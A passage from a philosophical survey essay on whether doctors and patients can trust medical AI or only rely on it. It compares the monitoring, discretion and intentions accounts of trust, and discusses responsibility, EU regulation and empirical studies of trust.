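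Ferrario's 2025 account has no shared-goal condition. Ferrario counts the tide among the things people rely on, and holds that people trust, to some degree, anything they rely on. On this account, then, Stan trusts Jane and a sailor trusts the tide. Trust in the sunrise would be about as high as trust can be, since everyone is sure of it and nobody checks. Ferrario could accept these results as harmless effects of a technical definition. Ferrario could instead limit the account to people and AI, but would need a reason for the limit.

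Hatherley's view handles both cases easily. Stan might feel unlucky if Jane stayed at home, but he could hardly feel betrayed, and people don't resent the sun. The case of the woman and the detective is harder for Hatherley's view because it involves a readiness to feel betrayed without trust.

Keren's idea may do better than either. Stan stops watching Jane because he has enough evidence, or because a neighbour might notice him. Brendan's reason for not checking up on Dr Smith is that she is conscientious and checking would be out of place. If trust requires a reason like Brendan's, Stan doesn't trust Jane however little he watches her. Loi and colleagues are sympathetic to this idea but don't build it into their measure, and they doubt that anyone can define such reasons without already using the concept of trust. Requiring such a reason would also make medical AI harder to trust. A program's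 accuracy can make checking a waste of time, but it is difficult to see how it could make checking inappropriate, since a program would not be hurt, as a colleague might be, to find a doctor redoing all its work.

### Patients' trust and doctors' trust

The two sides are also partly writing about different relationships. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò are concerned with doctors' trust in AI, and Hatherley mainly with patients' trust in their doctors. Patients can seldom check a diagnosis, whether it comes from a doctor or a program. If Brendan expects to benefit from both and monitors neither, then on the monitoring account he fully trusts both, so the account doesn't capture the loss Hatherley fears. Hatherley's concept is just as unhelpful for doctors. On his view, Bob and his quicker colleagues all merely rely on the AI, so he needs another term for the difference in how carefully they check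 it, which could matter a great deal to patients.

Joel Hanhart and Anat Zohar draw on both sides in *When the Algorithm Speaks First*. They adopt the monitoring account and conclude that doctors should not trust an AI's output for an individual patient, but should rely on it only as far as they have validated it. They also use the account to explain automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer uncritically, as monitored reliance turning into trust. They reserve trust for developers, regulators and hospitals, who make commitments and can answer for breaking them. They leave open Hatherley's stronger claim that nobody can ever trust the systems themselves.

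Doctors' trust in AI may also affect patients' trust in doctors. Brendan counts on Dr Smith to notice when the program gets his case wrong. The more she trusts it, in the sense of relying on it without monitoring, the less she checks, and the less he can trust her to catch its mistakes. A hospital that encouraged its doctors to trust AI in this sense could contribute to the loss of trust that Hatherley predicted. That loss might be acceptable if the program were accurate enough.

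## Other views of trust in AI, and what depends on the choice

The monitoring account separates trust from obligation and blame. Other philosophers have tried to keep the connection without assuming that a program has feelings or duties, usually by including the people who made it in their accounts.

### Intentions built into the software

Georg Starke and colleagues defend trust in medical AI in *Intentional machines* (2022). They distinguish three aspects of such trust: reliability, competence and intentions. Their dispute with Hatherley is about intentions. In their survey of the debate, *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (2025), Durán and Pozzi explain that for Starke and colleagues, reliability means freedom from malfunctions, and competence means valid and accurate predictions.

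Starke and colleagues borrow an example from the sociologist Bruno Latour to show that an object can act in a weak sense. In the first half of the twentieth century, some tenants in Berlin had a front-door key that they had to push through the keyhole to the other side after unlocking the door. They could remove it only once they had locked the door behind them, so the key made them lock the door, as its designer wanted. Starke and colleagues think that medical AI is an agent in the same weak sense, and that what it does reflects its developers' intentions. If a program discriminates against some patients, people have less reason to trust its intentions.

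Hatherley replies that a key or a program can influence people without caring about them or owing them anything. A dining table has no wish to impress anyone, even if the carpenter built it to impress the family. In the same way, a doctor who trusts a program because she trusts its developers really trusts only the developers and relies on the program.

Starke and colleagues had already conceded part of this. They call such trust "indirect", according to the passage quoted in *I don’t think people are ready to trust these algorithms*, an interview study on diagnosing rare diseases. Hatherley's thesis gives the word as "direct", which makes their claim look stronger than it was. The study's interviewees thought it important to trust those who develop and use the tools, but said that one must also trust how well the tools perform, which Hatherley would call reliance.

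It can also be hard to read developers' intentions from what a program does. A program used to allocate healthcare resources in the United States gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally sick white patients, although its data did not include race. Starke, Gille and colleagues (2025) explain in *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* that the program had estimated patients' needs from the cost of their care, which is not a neutral measure of need. The scores showed that the program was unfair, but not whether its developers were careless, indifferent or trying to save money.

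### Giving the software discretion

Hatherley's 2020 article cited Philip Nickel for the link between trust and obligation, but Nickel thinks this link is compatible with trust in AI. In *Trust in medical artificial intelligence*, Nickel (2022) proposes that a doctor trusts an AI when she gives it discretion over a question that matters, because she expects that it will answer well and that it ought to. Discretion is the authority to settle a question that no rule settles in advance. For example, a doctor may once have used her own observations and a little data to decide whether a frail patient should have a certain treatment. If she now goes largely by a program's colour-coded risk score, she has given the program some of her discretion.

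The "ought" comes from what the program is for. Nickel calls the program "the object, but not the bearer, of a moral obligation". The people who develop and deploy it have the obligation to make it work as it should, and they owe this to the doctor whose judgement it replaces.

Nickel's account avoids one weakness of the monitoring account. By Loi and colleagues' measure, a doctor who is too busy to check a poor program trusts it fully. On Nickel's account she doesn't trust it at all, because giving something authority only for lack of a better option isn't trust. Nickel also points out that, on the monitoring account, a doctor who trusts a program unwisely can blame only herself.

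Hatherley objects that an automatic pencil sharpener also ought to do its job, yet nobody trusts one. This overlooks the half of Nickel's definition that requires giving the trusted thing discretion, which nobody gives a pencil sharpener.

Hatherley's other objection is more serious. Nickel sketches a "reductive" view, on which we can translate the moral content of claims about trust in AI into claims about people and institutions. On this view, the doctor trusts the developers through the program. Hatherley answers that if the translation works, trust in AI is just trust in developers.

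Nickel's best response is that the doctor still makes a separate judgement about the program. She has probably never met its developers, and good developers can produce a bad program. Nickel compares her to a listener who forms a view of a composer through the music, perhaps without knowing the composer's name. But the doctor could assess the program separately while merely relying on it. Hatherley is right that the obligations belong entirely to people, and Nickel doesn't deny it. Nickel also explains why these developers owe doctors more than the makers of other new equipment do: they have invited doctors to hand over part of their judgement.

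Ferrario and others have since supported Nickel's idea. Ferrario was one of 18 experts who took part in a consensus process that began at a workshop in Lausanne in 2022. Starke and colleagues report that the experts agreed to define trust in medical AI as giving a system discretionary power over a specific task. They also agreed that trusting leaves people vulnerable to betrayal, which Hatherley had said the monitoring account left out. Their agreement is weak evidence against Hatherley, because the organisers recruited people who work on trust in AI and acknowledge that this biased the group towards those who find the notion useful.

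### Whether calculated trust is only reliance

Like Hatherley, Ryan (2020, *In AI We Trust*) denies that AI can have good will or deserve blame. Ryan also considers "rational" accounts of trust, which require only a sensible prediction that the trusted party will do what it is trusted to do. AI can meet this requirement, but Ryan argues that these accounts describe only reliance.

Ryan uses the philosopher Nancy Potter's example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can predict his behaviour and rely on it, but they don't trust him. If he started treating them badly, he would disappoint them but not betray them.

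Ryan's objection appears to cover the monitoring account, which Durán and Pozzi class as a rational account, but the monitoring account is about checking rather than prediction. If the women keep a record of everything their employer says, both views imply that they rely on him without much trust. The views differ only if the women have stopped watching him because they are sure that fear of the law will keep him in line. The monitoring account then implies that they trust him, which is as hard to accept as the claim that Stan trusts Jane.

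Durán and Pozzi share Hatherley's doubt that a doctor who stops checking an AI system is doing more than relying on it. They find problems with the other defences of trust in AI, and also with the view that people trust only the developers, because developers can't always foresee what a system that learns will do. They conclude that researchers should work out how to establish reliability before asking whether a moral kind of trust in AI is possible.

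Anyone who adopts Hatherley's phrase "reliable AI" also has to show that the AI is reliable. Many researchers hope to do this by making algorithms transparent. They often use a second program to explain the first, but then they need assurance that the explanation is accurate, which may require a third program. Durán has helped develop an alternative, computational reliabilism, which holds that people are justified in believing a program's outputs if the process behind them produces scientifically valid results more often than not. The evidence can come from technical tests, the science that went into the program, and scrutiny by other researchers, so no one has to look inside the algorithm.

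Computational reliabilism also has problems. A program can be reliable overall and still tell a patient with cancer that they are healthy, and Durán and Pozzi leave open whether doctors may keep relying on it after such an error. It is also unclear how much evidence of each kind is enough. Replacing "trustworthy" with "reliable" would therefore leave regulators with much of the same work.

### Whether trust is the right thing to worry about

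Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, doubts that trust is the issue and makes three objections to Hatherley. One is that AI can be trustworthy on at least one account of trust. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh says that calling an artificial agent trustworthy means that people believe it will do what it is supposed and expected to do. Mainz thinks an account of trust between agents is more relevant than one of trust between persons. This objection only slightly weakens Hatherley's argument, which was about the familiar accounts, and Mainz takes no position on whether Coeckelbergh's account reduces trust to reliability.

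Mainz also asks why it would matter if Hatherley were right, since criticising medical AI for not being trustworthy is like criticising a beloved vintage sports car for not loving its owner back. People mostly care whether an algorithm's outputs are accurate and consistent, though they should also care about bias.

This is persuasive about the software, but Hatherley was worried about what patients would lose if it replaced doctors they trusted. If patients could trust the software as they had trusted their doctors, their trust would have moved elsewhere and there would be no deficit. Whether people can genuinely trust AI therefore matters to Hatherley's overall argument, although Nickel writes that it "hardly matters" because better software would displace doctors either way.

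Finally, Mainz objects to the claim that trust creates obligations. In the counterexample, a doctor and his patient are both Jehovah's Witnesses, and the patient will survive surgery only if his daughter gives blood for a transfusion. The patient refuses the transfusion and tells the doctor that he trusts him not to mention this option to Clara, the patient's wife, who is an atheist. The doctor welcomes his trust and stays silent, and the patient dies. If trust creates moral obligations, the doctor was morally obliged not to tell Clara. Mainz finds this implausible, whatever the law on confidentiality requires.

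The case is not decisive. Many people would say that the doctor did have a moral duty to keep the secret, and those who disagree could say that something more important outweighed it. Ryan gives a similar example, in which a friend confides that he has kidnapped a politician and is keeping him in the basement. Telling the police would betray the friend's trust, but the betrayal would be justified. If Mainz is right that a doctor's duties don't come from being trusted, Hatherley would need to change his explanation of where they come from. He could still keep his conclusion about AI, because doctors would still have duties and AI has none.

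Another argument for paying less attention to trust is political. Trusting makes people vulnerable, so a government that tries to correct a "deficit" of public trust in AI may be encouraging people to take risks without protecting them. It would do better to make reliance safe through enforceable regulation and let trust develop if institutions earn it. The Lausanne experts accepted the idea of trust in AI but gave similar advice. They wanted institutions to use AI in a trustworthy way, and warned that marketing could increase trust without making anything more trustworthy. Hatherley and Ferrario could both support such a policy without settling their dispute.

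### Who answers for harm

Hatherley thinks the choice of words has consequences. In his view, medical AI already makes it hard to say who is responsible when a patient is harmed. Many people contribute to a decision, and sometimes nobody has enough control over a program to answer for what it does. Doctors may also use software as a "moral buffer" to distance themselves from the results.

He follows Ryan in arguing that talk of trusting AI makes this worse. It implies that the program has motives or duties, so hospitals and companies can more easily deny their own responsibility. Patients who think nobody will be held responsible for harm will be reluctant to trust their doctors. So even if patients never trust a program, calling it trustworthy could weaken their trust in the doctors who use it.

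Some advice to developers supports this worry. Nickel cites an article by Keng Siau and Weiyu Wang, written for programmers and managers, which recommends presenting an AI as a humanoid or a loyal pet to help people start trusting it. Presenting a program to patients as a loyal pet encourages them to misunderstand it.

Nickel nonetheless gives a good reply to the argument about responsibility. Confusion over who is responsible for a medical AI is better explained by the number of people and organisations that design, deploy and maintain it than by the word "trust". The problems Hatherley lists would all remain if everyone spoke of reliance instead. Nickel argues that talk of trust can even help to assign responsibility, because developers who invite doctors to trust a program take on a duty to make it deserve that trust. A company that had advertised its program as trustworthy would be in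 a weak position to blame a doctor for trusting it.

Hatherley offers no evidence that people who speak of trusting AI hold companies less responsible than people who speak of relying on it. His argument is a prediction about how language affects blame, which an experiment could test. It still has some force against the monitoring account, which attaches no duties to being trusted. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò give "trust" a narrow meaning, but a patient who hears that a hospital trusts its software is unlikely to know that.

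The European Union has kept the word "trustworthy" while also making rules about responsibility. Its AI Act uses that word and related ones more than 20 times, as Ho and Caals (2024) note in *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment*. The Act sorts AI systems mainly by the risks they pose to health, safety and fundamental rights, and sets requirements accordingly. Ho and Caals interpret these requirements as proxies for trustworthiness, meant to assure people that using a system will not harm them. On this reading, trustworthiness depends on rules, companies and regulators together, so the software doesn't need to have good will. Ho and Caals think the standard proxies won't be adequate when companies test systems in real-world conditions or in a "regulatory sandbox", a distinct space the Act sets up for trying out new AI.

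In its 2019 guidelines, the EU expert group asked people to trust the technology, the organisations behind it and the wider social system in which they use it. Of these, Ryan rejects only trust in the technology. The group also called for mechanisms to ensure responsibility and accountability before and after deployment. So it called AI "trustworthy" and still demanded that people answer for it, although the demand doesn't guarantee that they will.

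### What evidence can settle

Hatherley's prediction about patients can be tested. *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics* describes interviews with patients at a hospital that used such tools. Their trust in the AI was based on good experiences with health professionals, confidence in professional expertise, and having professionals who would be accountable. One man recalled a hernia operation, a knee replacement and treatment for his shoulder, and concluded that the staff at his present hospital were very skilful too.

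The interviews suggest that trust in doctors can extend to the software they use, which is close to what Nickel and Starke describe. But the interviews can't show whether using AI changes how much patients trust doctors. The patients also expected professionals to remain in charge, whereas Hatherley worries about what happens when doctors defer to the software. A better test would be to tell a random half of a group of patients that their doctor had followed an AI's recommendation, and then compare the two halves' trust in the doctor.

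Judging the risks of low monitoring also requires evidence. Nickel describes automation bias as widely documented, and notes that doctors sometimes start from an automated diagnosis and don't correct enough for its errors. Doctors can also lose skills they no longer practise, so checking less now may make them worse at checking later. Loi and colleagues' formula for trust doesn't include this risk.

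Some systems issue some results without a doctor's check. Starke and colleagues discuss a program that reads chest X-rays, writes the report itself when it finds nothing wrong, and passes the remaining scans to radiologists. In a test on about 10,000 X-rays from Finland, it flagged 99.8% of the abnormal scans (its sensitivity) and cleared 36.4% of the normal ones (its specificity). At that rate, about two in every thousand abnormal scans would receive a normal report without a radiologist seeing them. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how many abnormalities radiologists miss when they read every scan, and not on whether the arrangement is called trust.

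Researchers have to decide what they mean by trust before they can measure it. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the judgement that a system is trustworthy, the attitude of being willing to rely on it, and behaviour such as following its advice. Studies measure all three as trust, and the results can differ. In one cross-cultural study the paper cites, people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but revised their judgements to a similar extent after advice from either. Patients might likewise say in a survey that they distrust medical AI and then do what it recommends.

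Definitions of trust vary just as much. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* cites an analysis that collected more than 300 from psychology, sociology and economics. An influential one from 1995 defines trust as willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control them. It has something in common with both sides because it mentions both monitoring and the vulnerability that Baier emphasised. Ferrario also worked with Michaela Benk and others on a 2024 review of 24 years of empirical research on trust in AI. According to Starke and colleagues, the review found a lack of diversity in the discussion and called for a broader range of perspectives.

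A survey question such as "Do you trust ChatGPT?" can't test the monitoring account. Researchers would have to record how much time and effort doctors spend checking the program's answers, and how often they accept wrong ones. Even then, Hatherley could describe careless doctors as relying on the program too much, while Ferrario, Loi and Viganò could say, from the same data, that the doctors trusted it without good reason.

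Studies of language are more directly relevant to what "trust" means. Starke and colleagues argued in *Intentional machines* that people commonly speak of trusting bridges, cars and institutions, and that a word's meaning usually lies in its use. Hatherley replied that people also commonly say "jealous" when they mean "envious", which doesn't change what either word means. Jealousy is the fear of losing what one has, and envy is the desire for what someone else has.

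Everett and colleagues cite a preprint in which participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI", but not "I trust the moon". This is a problem for Hatherley's comparison of AI with the sun, because ordinary speakers seem to distinguish AI from such objects. But the participants also thought that AI could have good intentions. If that is why the sentence sounded natural to them, they were making the mistake that Hatherley and Ryan warn about.
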